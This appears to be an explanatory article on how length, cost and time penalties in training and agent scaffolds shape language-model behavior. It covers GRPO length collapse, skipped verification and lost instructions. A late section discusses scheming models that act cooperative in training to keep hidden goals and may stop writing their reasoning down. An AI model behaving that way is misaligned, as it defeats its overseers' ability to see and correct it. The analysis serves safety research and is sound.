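# How length, cost and speed penalties change what AI systems do

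## Where efficiency pressure enters an AI system

An efficiency penalty is any term, limit or setting that favors using fewer tokens, less time, less memory or less money, regardless of the task. Developers apply these penalties when they train a language model. The companies that serve the model to customers add their own, and so do the programs that turn it into an assistant or an agent. When a user asks for a bug fix, the penalty favors the attempt that uses fewer resources, whether or not it fixes the bug. Much of the time the two goals are compatible, since a good part of what models write is repetition. When they conflict, the system may reason less, skip a check or lose an instruction, and the user sees only the result.

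Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and providers bill by the token. A model produces its output one token after another, so longer outputs also take longer. Most current models write out their reasoning, also called chain of thought, before they answer, and this can be many times the length of the answer. Analytics Vidhya's *7 Kimi K3 Features That Make Every Other Model Feel Outdated* includes a sample program that prices Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that rate, a 500-token answer costs less than a cent. Adding 20,000 tokens of reasoning raises the cost to about 31 cents and, at an assumed 50 tokens a second, increases the wait from ten seconds to nearly seven minutes.

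Some of the reasoning that models write is unnecessary. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys dozens of methods for shortening it, starting from the observation that models produce long chains of reasoning even for trivial questions. Longer reasoning does not reliably give better answers, and the best length depends on the task. There are therefore good reasons to push models to be brief, but a single pressure acts on easy and hard tasks alike unless someone designs it to distinguish between them.

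### Following one request

The earliest efficiency pressure on a coding agent comes from training, months before a programmer asks it to repair a failing test. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries training tasks, software scores the attempts, and training pushes the model toward the attempts that scored higher. A length penalty is a part of that score that falls as the output grows longer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of how developers build such scores, classifies it as a soft constraint, typically combined with a term for correctness. With this penalty, the shorter of two correct repairs scores higher, regardless of why it is shorter. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that a recommendation model's reasoning may be short because the user's intent was obvious, or because the model guessed something popular without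 using the input.

Training also needs a point at which each attempt must end. A token limit sets that point, and the software stops the model or discards the output once the limit is passed. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) distinguishes sharply between a fixed limit, which doesn't penalize tokens within it, and a length penalty, which applies to every token, including the ones the reasoning needs.

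Time can also serve as the cut-off. When the company Reflection trained its model Beam, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% ran for more than an hour. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), engineers therefore set deadlines by type of task and discarded the attempts that missed them. As a result, the model learns nothing from a slow attempt that was on its way to a correct answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into a pressure toward brevity that nobody had designed. When many attempts run side by side, the short ones finish first and fill the early rounds of training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that engineers could discard some of these short attempts to keep the model from overfitting to very short outputs.

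The programmer's request then arrives with an effort setting, which the user or the product chooses to control how much the model reasons before it acts. Customers of DeepSeek's programming interface choose between "low", "high" and "max", which correspond to 50, 75 and 100 on a scale from 1 to 100. The number goes into the system prompt, the block of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The setting works because DeepSeek trained the model with a penalty on each token of reasoning, and made that penalty smaller when the number was higher.

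Instructions in the system prompt can push a model toward more reasoning or toward brevity. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) specifies a passage for the model's highest effort mode that calls for an "absolute maximum" of reasoning with "no shortcuts permitted". In other products, the instructions call for brevity. Anthropic's 2026 changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, included word limits and a lower effort setting.

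An agent's scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits, which may be on tokens, time or steps. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) proposes a fixed token budget per task or session, with a controller that lets the model explore and verify freely while the budget is ample and biases it toward brevity and immediate action as the budget runs down. Verification tends to come late in a task, so a controller like this would push the programmer's agent to finish quickly just when it should be rerunning the test.

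*DeskCraft* (2026), a test of agents that operate professional desktop software, shows how much a step limit can matter. The model Kimi K2.6 had completed 17.0% of the tasks by its 25th step, 34.3% by its 100th and 35.7% by its 181st, with no further successes beyond step 200. Stopping the runs at 25 steps would therefore have lost about half of the successes, while stopping them at 150 would have lost almost none. These figures come from long runs, and an agent that knew it had only 25 steps might have worked differently, for better or worse.

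The agent's conversation grows as it works, but it has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Scaffolds often replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Some systems delete text instead. DeepSeek's V3.2 model dropped all its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so it had to rebuild its understanding of the problem from scratch. For V4, which has a window of a million tokens, the company kept that rule in ordinary chat but preserved all the reasoning when the model uses tools.

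The last place where efficiency pressure enters is the machinery that runs the model. Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time but makes the numbers less precise. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that stores most of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in four bits. The rounding is applied during the later part of training so that the model can adapt to it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash extends four-bit storage to the cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already read. Together with changes to the architecture, this reduces the main cache to 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million-token conversation, roughly a quarter of what its predecessor needed. The developers call the performance loss from the four-bit cache "marginal".

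### How common length penalties are

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, is an early case in which a developer described efficiency pressure explicitly. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) notes that RL tends to make a model's responses much longer, and that outside reasoning-heavy fields the benefit often does not justify the cost. Moonshot therefore set a maximum number of tokens for each response throughout RL, depending on the type of task. It cut off responses that exceeded the limit and penalized them. The company reported much better token efficiency "across all domains".

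Half a year later, Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reported that models trained under rigid token budgets often could not make use of larger ones. Given more tokens for a hard problem, they fell back on truncated patterns of reasoning. Moonshot calls this length-overfitting and addressed it by alternating phases of training with and without the budget, which cut output by 25 to 30% with a negligible effect on performance. The report also describes a limit on time. K2.5's agents can split work among subagents that run in parallel, and the limit applies to the longest branch at each stage, so the training favors finishing sooner over doing the least total work.

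Several 2026 training recipes for open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run, include length penalties. DeepSeek trained each of V4's effort modes with a different length penalty and context window, then merged the results into one model. Beam's recipe combines a length penalty with a token budget that depends on the effort setting, and an attempt that exhausts the budget gets no credit for correctness. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka's comparison of published recipes from mid-2026, describes two more. Nvidia adjusted scores for length on about 2.5% of the prompts in one stage of training Nemotron 3 Ultra. Thinking Machines Lab set the per-token penalty for its model Inkling according to a requested effort level between 0 and 1, but did not publish the formula.

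This is good evidence that the practice is common, but a poor basis for estimating how common, because Raschka picked well-known models and left out those whose reports show an effort setting without explaining how training produced it. The reports that mention RL at several effort levels also vary greatly in detail. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), for example, lists such training as a highlight but doesn't specify a penalty. Developers who train for several effort levels don't always steer customers toward the lower ones. K3's default is "max", according to Moonshot AI's documentation.

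The penalties did not necessarily do damage. Beam got better at software engineering during RL with the length penalty in place, and the trained model matched its earlier performance with fewer tokens. It is hard to say how much the penalty contributed to these gains, because the model was learning the tasks at the same time.

Closed laboratories disclose far less. OpenAI has not published how it trains the effort settings of its GPT-5 models, so outsiders mostly have to infer it. Raschka suspects a mix of training on examples of different lengths and RL with different length penalties. This is based largely on gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, which take their effort level from a line in the system prompt, and on the way output length rises with the setting. The guess is reasonable, but effort settings alone do not prove that a length penalty was used, since training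 on examples could produce the same settings.

### Trained habits, stated limits and lost information

A change in behavior is "extreme" when it is out of proportion to the size of the pressure. It would be extreme, for example, if a slight rise in a length penalty made a model stop reasoning altogether. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), on a family of small models that reason before making a decision, provides an example of familiar trade-offs that hurt performance without being extreme. A penalty that began at 512 tokens roughly halved the reasoning, and accuracy on the developers' paired test fell to 52.9%. With no length penalty, accuracy reached 61.7%, but about a third of the reasoning failed to end within the 4,096 tokens available, compared with a tenth when the penalty began at 3,072 tokens.

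Pressure is "hidden" when the people who see the behavior do not see the pressure behind it, even if that pressure has been publicly disclosed. DeepSeek has published its length penalty, but a person using an app built on the model sees only a hasty answer if they do not know that the app's maker chose the "low" tier.

The model also has different evidence of a penalty it trained under, a limit someone tells it about, and a loss of information it cannot notice. These three are easy to confuse. A training penalty doesn't appear in the text the model reads. It has already shaped the model's habits, which can persist when tokens are plentiful, as in the length-overfitting that Moonshot found. Raising the limit afterwards does not necessarily restore the longer reasoning.

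A stated limit is part of the text the model reads, so the model can plan around it and a developer can change it quickly. Many limits are never stated. For example, the software released with Nemotron 3 Ultra can cut off the model's reasoning at a chosen length and move it straight to the answer. An effort setting combines a stated instruction with a trained habit, because the model reads a short line whose effect depends on the penalties paired with it in training. Raschka likewise says that DeepSeek's "no shortcuts" passage would not have the same effect on a model without that training.

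When information is lost, an agent may have no sign that anything is missing. If a programmer starts by telling an agent not to touch the production database, and a later summary leaves that instruction out, the agent working from the summary has no reason to slow down or ask. An agent that knows its budget is short can at least report that it left the tests unrun, but it can't report a missing instruction if nothing in its context suggests there was one. Rounding a model's weights can likewise change an answer without leaving any sign of the change in the text.

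## Why a small cost per step can change behavior abruptly

An agent stands in a corridor, one step from an exit worth −1 and six steps from an exit worth +1. Each time step subtracts c from its score, whether it walks or stands still. The good exit therefore returns 1 − 6c in total, and the bad one returns −1 − c. When c is 0.1, these totals are 0.4 and −1.1, so the agent takes the good exit. At 0.39 it still walks the six steps, although both totals are now negative, but at 0.41 it takes the bad exit.

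The agent behaves the same way at every cost per step below 0.4, so a developer can't predict the change from its behavior. The change is also hard to see in the total score. Any fixed plan scores G − cN, where G is the expected value of the exit it reaches, c is the cost per step and N is the expected number of steps. Plotted against c, this is a straight line that falls faster for longer plans. The best plan at a given cost is the one whose line is highest there. Two lines cross where c equals the difference in G divided by the difference in N, which here is 2/5. As c rises from 0.39 to 0.41, the best available score falls only from −1.34 to −1.41, while the value of the exit drops from +1 to −1. A developer who plots only the total score would see a small dip, but would see the failure at once if they plotted the task reward separately from the penalty.

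Trained models don't maximize reward perfectly, so their behavior may not switch exactly at the threshold. RL can only reinforce what the model tries. An agent that never tries the bad exit may keep walking the six steps to the good one even when the cost per step is well above 0.4, and an agent that hasn't yet found the good exit may settle for the bad one at a far lower cost per step.

### The textbook grid

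Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a more complex version of the same problem. A robot starts in the lower left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square walled off. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. The robot moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is.

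*Making Complex Decisions* (Thomas, 2011) reproduces the textbook's cost thresholds for *CMPSCI 383*, a 2011 UMass course that required the third edition. The table lists the thresholds as costs, along with the textbook's standard case of 0.04. Other policies are best in the gaps between the ranges.

| Cost per step | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (each step earns points) | Avoids both exits forever |
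| 0 to 0.0221 | Never risks the −1 exit, however long that takes |
| 0.04 | Takes the long way round, with a small remaining risk |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Takes the shortest route to +1, past the −1 exit |
| Above 1.6284 | Generally makes for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |

Some of these decisions are close. From the third square of the bottom row, the robot can reach +1 in three moves by passing right beside the −1 exit, or in seven by going back around the wall. At a cost of 0.04 per step, the longer route reduces the total reward by at least 0.16, but it avoids a roughly one-in-ten chance of slipping into the −1 exit. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) calculates the expected value of each first move as 0.6511 for the longer route and 0.6323 for the shortcut. Because these values are so close, raising the cost to 0.09 per step is enough to make the robot take the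 shortcut.

At the lowest step costs, the robot walks into the wall over and over when it is next to the −1 exit, because from there a slip can only carry it sideways to safety. It slips on one try in five, so getting away takes five turns on average, which is worthwhile when the penalty per turn is tiny. A small reward for every step is worse than a small cost, because the best policy is then never to finish. Rewarding a model for each token of reasoning would also give it an incentive never to finish.

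At a penalty of 0.4 per step, the corridor agent stops going to the good exit, but the robot in the grid still heads for +1. This is because quitting early saves five steps in the corridor but only one from the robot's starting square. The threshold at which behavior changes therefore depends on the task. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 30% of the time with 20,000 tokens of reasoning and 5% of the time by guessing in 50 tokens. Reasoning is worthwhile only if the penalty is below about 0.0000125 points per token. On an easier problem, where 1,000 tokens raise accuracy from 60% to 95%, reasoning is worthwhile up to about 0.00037. As a uniform penalty increases, the model would stop reasoning on the hard problem first.

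### Wolves that ran into boulders

A student-built game from China, whose story spread online in 2021, shows how a time penalty can affect an agent that is still learning. As the story is usually told, two wolves had 20 seconds to catch six sheep. A wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for hitting a boulder, which ended its run. The students also deducted 0.1 point per second to make the wolves hurry. After long training, the wolves often ran straight into a boulder.

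Under these scores, a competent hunter does better by hunting than by crashing. A wolf that runs around for 20 seconds and catches nothing loses 2 points, and one that crashes immediately loses about 1. If a wolf has a probability p of catching one sheep by the end, hunting returns an average of 10p − 2 points, which beats crashing once p passes 10%. Beginners fall short of that, and a wolf that crashes in the first second gets no practice, so a penalty that would not deter a skilled agent can stop a beginner from ever becoming skilled. The story comes from retellings of a student project rather than a published experiment, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens, but the arithmetic holds regardless.

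### When a check stops paying

Suppose a language model needs 2,000 tokens to answer a question and is right 90% of the time. Checking the answer takes another 1,000 tokens and raises accuracy to 95%. Training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts a penalty for every token. The check adds 0.05 points on average before the penalty, so it stops being worthwhile once the penalty for 1,000 tokens exceeds 0.05. The break-even penalty, at which a step's average gain equals its penalty, is therefore 0.00005 points per token.

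The best policy changes abruptly at a penalty of 0.00005 points per token. Raising the penalty from 0.00004 to 0.00006 changes the best policy from checking everything to checking nothing, which raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 10%. A developer could easily regard a penalty of 0.00005 as mild, because it takes only 0.1 points off a 2,000-token answer, a tenth of the reward for getting it right.

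Penalizing length only in correct answers makes checking slightly less attractive in this example. With a penalty of λ per token, the expected score is 0.9 × (1 − 2,000λ) without checking and 0.95 × (1 − 3,000λ) with it. The two are equal when λ is about 0.0000476, slightly below the earlier threshold, because checking produces more correct answers and so more answers are penalized. The rule may have other merits, such as not rewarding a wrong answer for being short.

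The threshold also falls as the model improves. If the model is right 99% of the time and a check raises that to 99.5%, the check still halves the errors, but it now adds only 0.005 points, so the break-even penalty is a tenth of what it was. A penalty that was too small to stop the model from checking early in training can therefore stop it later, even if nobody changes the penalty. The threshold is also low while the model is still bad at checking. If its early checks raise accuracy from 90% to only 91%, the break-even penalty is 0.00001, and the model may abandon checking before it gets good at it, much like the wolves.

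All of this assumes that the model checks either every answer or none. A model that can tell which answers are doubtful does much better. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are easy and the model gets 99% of them right, while the rest are hard and it gets 54% right, so that its overall accuracy is still 90%. If a check halves the errors in both groups, it is worth 0.23 points on a hard question and 0.005 on an easy one. With a penalty of 0.00006, the model should check only the hard questions. It would then get 5.4% of its answers wrong instead of 5%, while spending a fifth as many tokens on checks. Developers hope for this kind of trade-off when they penalize length. Whether they get it depends on how well the model can tell which answers are doubtful, and how much checking real models lose under a penalty has to be measured.

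### Errors that cost more in use than in training

In the training above, a wrong answer scores zero, so the model loses only the point it could have earned. Errors are often worse for users. Suppose that in actual use a correct answer gains 1 unit of value and a wrong one loses 20. Each error that the check prevents then makes a difference of 21 units, so checking is worth 1.05 units per answer rather than 0.05. It would still be worthwhile at any cost per token up to 0.00105.

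A penalty between 0.00005 and 0.00105 therefore trains the model to skip a check that the user would want. A 1,000-token check costs only 1.5 cents at Kimi K3's output price, but it is worth $1.05 if a correct answer is worth a dollar to the user.

The user's stakes have no effect on a habit the model has already learned. The same thing would happen in the corridor if someone changed the bad exit from −1 to −20 after training at a cost of 0.41 per step. The good exit would then be better at any cost per step below 4.2, but the trained agent would still run for the bad one, because it learned its behavior when that exit was worth −1. Asking a language model to check its work often helps, but the user has to know that the check is missing. Developers could instead penalize wrong answers more heavily during training. With 20 points off for each wrong answer, the break-even penalty in training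 would also be 0.00105.

The penalty can also be too small for a user's needs. Someone who wants ten rough ideas for a title, and will glance at each one, loses almost nothing from a bad suggestion, so even a little checking may waste their time. No single penalty fits both users, which is an argument for letting the effort setting vary with the task.

### Discounting as an unannounced time cost

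Many RL systems unintentionally penalize delay by multiplying a future reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step before it arrives. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that is six steps away counts as about 0.53. A developer may choose the factor for reasons other than hurrying the agent. As Gao explains, a factor of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of never reaching the next step. Discounting is also mathematically convenient because it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no fixed end.

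aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, a code notebook that accompanies the textbook, solves the grid at the standard cost of 0.04 per step, but with a discount factor of 0.9. Without discounting, the best policy at that cost takes the long way round. The notebook's policy takes the shortcut past the −1 exit, and its arrows match those printed for a cost of 0.4. Discounting changed the robot's route as much as more than doubling the step cost would have. The change seems to be accidental, because the notebook's commentary still describes the cautious route.

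Discounting and step costs have different effects. In the corridor, discounting alone would never make the agent prefer the bad exit, because a discounted +1 is still better than any negative number. Discounting matters when a smaller reward is closer than a larger one. In *Discount factor influence to policy estimation analysis*, Kostlivá, Straka and Švarný have students find the discount factor, γ, at which the best policy changes in a grid with exits worth 10 and 6. If the larger reward were five steps farther away, the best policy would change at a γ of about 0.903, where γ⁵ equals 0.6. Discounting also shrinks losses that arrive late. With γ at 0.9, damage that appears 100 steps after the action that caused it counts for less than 0.003% of its size.

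A deadline works differently because the best move changes as time runs out. The University of Waterloo's lecture notes *Markov Decision Process* show this with the same square beside the shortcut. With three moves left, the robot has to go straight for +1, but with 100 left it can safely take the long route. A discount factor reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay, so the agent has a reason to hurry even when it has unlimited time.

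A discount factor very close to 1 can still penalize length severely when it applies to every token. In the checking example, the check delays the reward by 1,000 tokens, so it is worthwhile only if γ to the power of 1,000 exceeds 0.9/0.95, which requires γ to be above about 0.999946. At 0.9999, the model does better by skipping the check. Recipes for training language models commonly set the factor to 1, which removes the discount, but reusing a value such as 0.99 from a game or robotics project creates a very strong preference for short answers.

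### Could a penalty on thinking discourage scheming?

A penalty on computation can suppress useful thinking, but some researchers hope it would also suppress a harmful kind. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) described how a model might come to have goals of its own and behave well during training only so that training would not change them. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines at length how likely this is. A scheming model has to work out what its trainers want and decide when to stop cooperating, while a model that simply wants to do the task can skip this reasoning. If training penalizes computation, it should favor the model that does less of it.

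Break-even reasoning makes the argument look strong at first. A schemer that hides perfectly scores no better on the training tasks than an honest model, despite its extra thinking. The break-even penalty for scheming is therefore zero, and any penalty at all counts against it, whereas the check in the earlier example breaks even at 0.00005 per token.

A length penalty may be too weak to discourage scheming. Carlsmith takes the extra computation that scheming requires seriously, but thinks it may be small compared with everything else a capable model computes. A schemer could follow a simple rule, such as cooperating unless something unusual turns up, instead of reconsidering its whole plan for every request. If scheming adds 20 tokens to an answer, a penalty of 0.00001 per token lowers the schemer's score by 0.0002 points, which a gain of 0.02 percentage points in accuracy would offset.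 Developers could raise the penalty, but for those 20 tokens to offset one percentage point of accuracy, it would have to be 0.0005 per token, ten times the level at which the model stops checking its answers.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to think that pressure for speed could produce the wrong goals. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but a baby who stubs a toe simply feels pain and avoids the cause, which is much faster than calculating how the injury affects its future descendants. Penalizing computation may likewise favor a model whose goal is quick to evaluate and usually agrees with the intended one, over a model that pursues the intended goal using more computation. Such a model could do harm when the two goals conflict, even if it isn't scheming.

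A length penalty is also a poor way to penalize thought, because it counts only the tokens a model writes and not the computation the model does internally before producing each one. In a standard language model, the amount of that computation per token is about the same whether or not any of it goes into scheming. A model that can decide whether to cooperate without writing anything down therefore incurs no penalty for the decision. If it previously reasoned about the decision in writing, a length penalty encourages it to stop writing that reasoning down.

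## How length penalties make reasoning training collapse

In the checking example, a penalty of 0.00001 points per token is too small to make the model skip its check. But under a widely used training method, a penalty of that size can push a model toward short answers as strongly as one a hundred times larger. Several research groups have seen models cut their reasoning in half with little loss of accuracy, then lose most of the rest, along with much of their accuracy, as training continued. Length collapse is this kind of training failure, in which outputs become too short to reason in and accuracy falls sharply.

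### Four ways to reward brevity

The simplest method ignores everything after a cut-off. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave an attempt 1 point if the correct answer appeared within a set number of tokens, and 0 otherwise. After training with a 2,000-token limit, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek's R1 family halved its output on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics contest, from 15,484 tokens to 7,574. Its accuracy fell only from 29.4% to 27.0%. The model still wrote almost four times the training limit on these problems, so it had not simply learned to stop at 2,000 tokens.

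Hou and colleagues partly chose this trade-off. They considered the versions of the model saved during training whose accuracy on earlier AIME contests had dropped by no more than a tenth, and picked the one with the shortest output. The larger QwQ-32B lost more accuracy. When they lowered its token limit in stages from 4,000 to 2,000, its output on AIME 2024 became 45% shorter and its accuracy fell from 78.8% to 72.5%.

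Developers can also put a target length in the prompt and score how closely the model meets it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used this formula, where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

correct − 0.0003 × |target − length|

An attempt that misses the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction loses 0.3 points, whether or not its answer is right. For users who only want a maximum length, Aggarwal and Welleck multiplied "correct" by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 0.5 for an answer exactly at the limit, higher for a shorter answer and lower for a longer one. On mathematics, the model trained with exact targets missed them by about 3% on average and scored about 1% below the same model trained without length control. The model trained with maximum lengths matched the one trained without length control. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes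 using both formulas on a commercial model, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

A score can also depend on how an attempt compares with other attempts at the same problem. At Moonshot AI, Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, added a length term to the score:

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A right answer receives the whole term, from +0.5 for the shortest attempt in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives the term only when the term is negative, so it can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short. The term always differs by a full point between the shortest and longest attempts, even when their lengths are close. If those two attempts were right answers of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, they would get +0.5 and −0.5, the same as if the longer one had run to 10,000. Moonshot trained the model for a while without the term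 before switching it on.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, left wrong answers at zero and took a discount off right ones:

correct × (1 − α × S)

S rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as an answer gets longer compared with the other right answers to the same problem. The developer sets α, the largest possible discount, below 1 so that even a very long right answer scores higher than a wrong one. After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on easy word problems with similar accuracy, and it used 16% fewer on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy.

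These methods are in common use. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), for example, compares its own method with a hard cut-off, a softer limit that phases the penalty in, and Kimi's relative term. How much pressure each method puts on a model also depends on how the training algorithm then converts scores into changes to the model.

### How GRPO cancels the size of a penalty

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the scores. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out, each attempt gets an advantage:

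advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and gets it wrong every time, in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Without a length penalty, all four score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on training. The table shows what happens when a developer subtracts a penalty for each token.

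| Length of wrong answer | Score at 0.00001 per token | Score at 0.001 per token | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.01 | −1 | +1.34 |
| 2,000 | −0.02 | −2 | +0.45 |
| 3,000 | −0.03 | −3 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 | −0.04 | −4 | −1.34 |

At the smaller penalty the mean is −0.025 and the spread is about 0.0112. Multiplying the penalty by 100 multiplies both the differences between the scores and the spread by 100, so their ratio stays the same. In a group with two right and two wrong answers and no penalty, each right answer gets +1. Training reinforces the wrong 1,000-token answer here more strongly than that.

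The same thing happens when all four answers are right. Every score and the mean rise by 1, so the advantages don't change. The longest right answer gets −1.34, which is worse than the −1 that a wrong answer gets in an evenly split group. The size of the length differences also cancels out. Answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens produce the same advantages, even though a three-token difference is trivial.

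The size of the penalty does matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because the gap between their rewards then accounts for most of the spread. Suppose the 2,000- and 3,000-token answers are right and the other two are wrong. At 0.00001 per token, the two wrong answers get −0.97 and −1.03, so length makes little difference. At 0.0001, they get −0.68 and −1.27. This would explain why *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found gradual effects when it weakened a penalty. Output grew steadily, while performance improved and then leveled off.

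The effect of a small length penalty therefore depends on how often the model's attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong. In groups of 16 attempts per problem, a model that is right 95% of the time gets every attempt right in 44% of groups. A model that is right 20% of the time gets every attempt wrong in about 3% of groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, when the score depends only on correctness, groups that are all right or all wrong give no training signal, and evenly split groups give the strongest. With a length penalty added, the groups that gave no signal train the model only to write shorter answers. DAPO, a related method, discards groups in which every score is the same, but it would keep these groups if it compared scores after subtracting the penalty.

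*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a small constant to the spread in the formula, which can limit the effect slightly. If that constant were 0.0001, the cancellation in the worked example would fail only at penalties of around 0.0000001 per token or less.

Removing the division restores the size of the penalty. In the worked example, the 1,000-token answer would then get +0.015 at the smaller penalty and +1.5 at the larger. Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO, but for a different reason. They did so because it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Moonshot's method for Kimi k1.5 and the method that Arora and Zanette used also subtract the mean without dividing by the spread.

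A full-strength push on length need not do harm if it moves answers toward a reasonable length. Aggarwal and Welleck used GRPO and applied their exact-length formula to wrong answers as well as right ones. With a target of 3,000 tokens, the four wrong answers in the example would get −1.41, 0, +1.41 and 0, whatever the weight on length. Training would pull the model toward 3,000 tokens, whereas an ordinary length penalty pulls it toward zero.

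### Why wrong answers grow long without a penalty

Developers had reason to add these penalties, because RL often makes outputs longer. Part of the growth comes from how common software computes the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The software averages the loss over the tokens of each attempt. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a thousandth of that in a 1,000-token answer but only a ten-thousandth in a 10,000-token one, so training discourages each token of a long wrong answer less. Among right answers, the averaging favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the credit.

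In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) derived a similar result for PPO, an older method that uses a second network to predict how well an attempt will turn out. At a common setting, the average loss is roughly proportional to −20R/T, where T is the length of the answer and R is the final reward minus the prediction. When R is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one. A model that keeps failing can therefore reduce its loss by writing longer answers.

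They tested this on four olympiad problems that a small model had never solved, so every attempt earned a reward of −0.5. As training continued, the loss fell and the answers grew longer, even though the extra length brought the model no closer to a solution. This experiment is better evidence than their observation that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the same model's wrong answers averaged 11,519 tokens and its right ones 3,518, but hard problems would lead to both more errors and longer attempts anyway.

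Fatemi and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about how this works in GRPO. They argue that a longer answer has more terms to add up as well as a larger number to divide by, so the average doesn't necessarily shrink. In their account, wrong answers grow because of how training affects the token that ends the answer. When an attempt has a negative advantage, training makes all of its tokens less likely, including the ending token, so the model becomes more likely to keep writing. Both accounts predict longer wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that removing the two divisions, by length and by spread, stopped wrong answers from growing while maintaining reasoning performance. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the same change when responses keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve.

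A length penalty can reverse this pressure in an all-wrong group. In the worked example, the shortest wrong answer has an advantage of +1.34 spread over 1,000 tokens, and the longest has −1.34 spread over 4,000. Training then reinforces each token of the short answer four times as strongly as it discourages each token of the long one.

### A collapse with a weight of 0.01

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), is the most direct study of the problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. Right answers earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. They varied the weight of a length term on wrong answers from 0 to 0.10. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens.

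| Training step | Weight 0, one run | Weight 0, another run | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

A length penalty with a weight of 0.01 changes the score of a wrong answer by at most 0.01 points over 8,192 tokens, or about a millionth of a point per token. At step 400, the model trained with this weight used half as many tokens and had lost only one percentage point of accuracy, but it went on to lose 23 points. The model trained with the largest weight, 0.10, collapsed most slowly. That would be surprising if the weight set the strength of the pressure, but it makes sense if GRPO largely cancels the weight's effect.

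Lee and colleagues conclude that the length term on wrong answers is the main cause. In their explanation, groups containing both right and wrong answers steadily push the model toward shorter wrong answers, and occasional groups with only wrong answers push it very strongly in the same direction. They attribute the collapse of the run with a weight of 0 to chance differences early in training, after which right answers became too short. They propose a reward that gives a brevity bonus only to right answers and reduces that bonus when accuracy drops.

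These five runs cannot establish that the length term on wrong answers caused the collapse. Four of them collapsed, including one without that term, which ended with the lowest accuracy of the five. Two runs lacked the term, so even if it made no difference, there was a 40% chance that the one surviving run would be among them. All five runs also had the brevity bonus for right answers. On problems that the model nearly always solves, that bonus alone produces the full-strength push in the worked example.

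A wider comparison in the same paper gives the diagnosis more support. All 8 runs that the authors class as having a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with 1 of the 6 runs with a bonus only for right answers or a simple threshold. But the runs also differed in other ways. One of the collapsed methods, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer a flat −1 in the formula as printed, with no length term. Moving it to the other group changes the comparison to 7 of 7 against 2 of 7.

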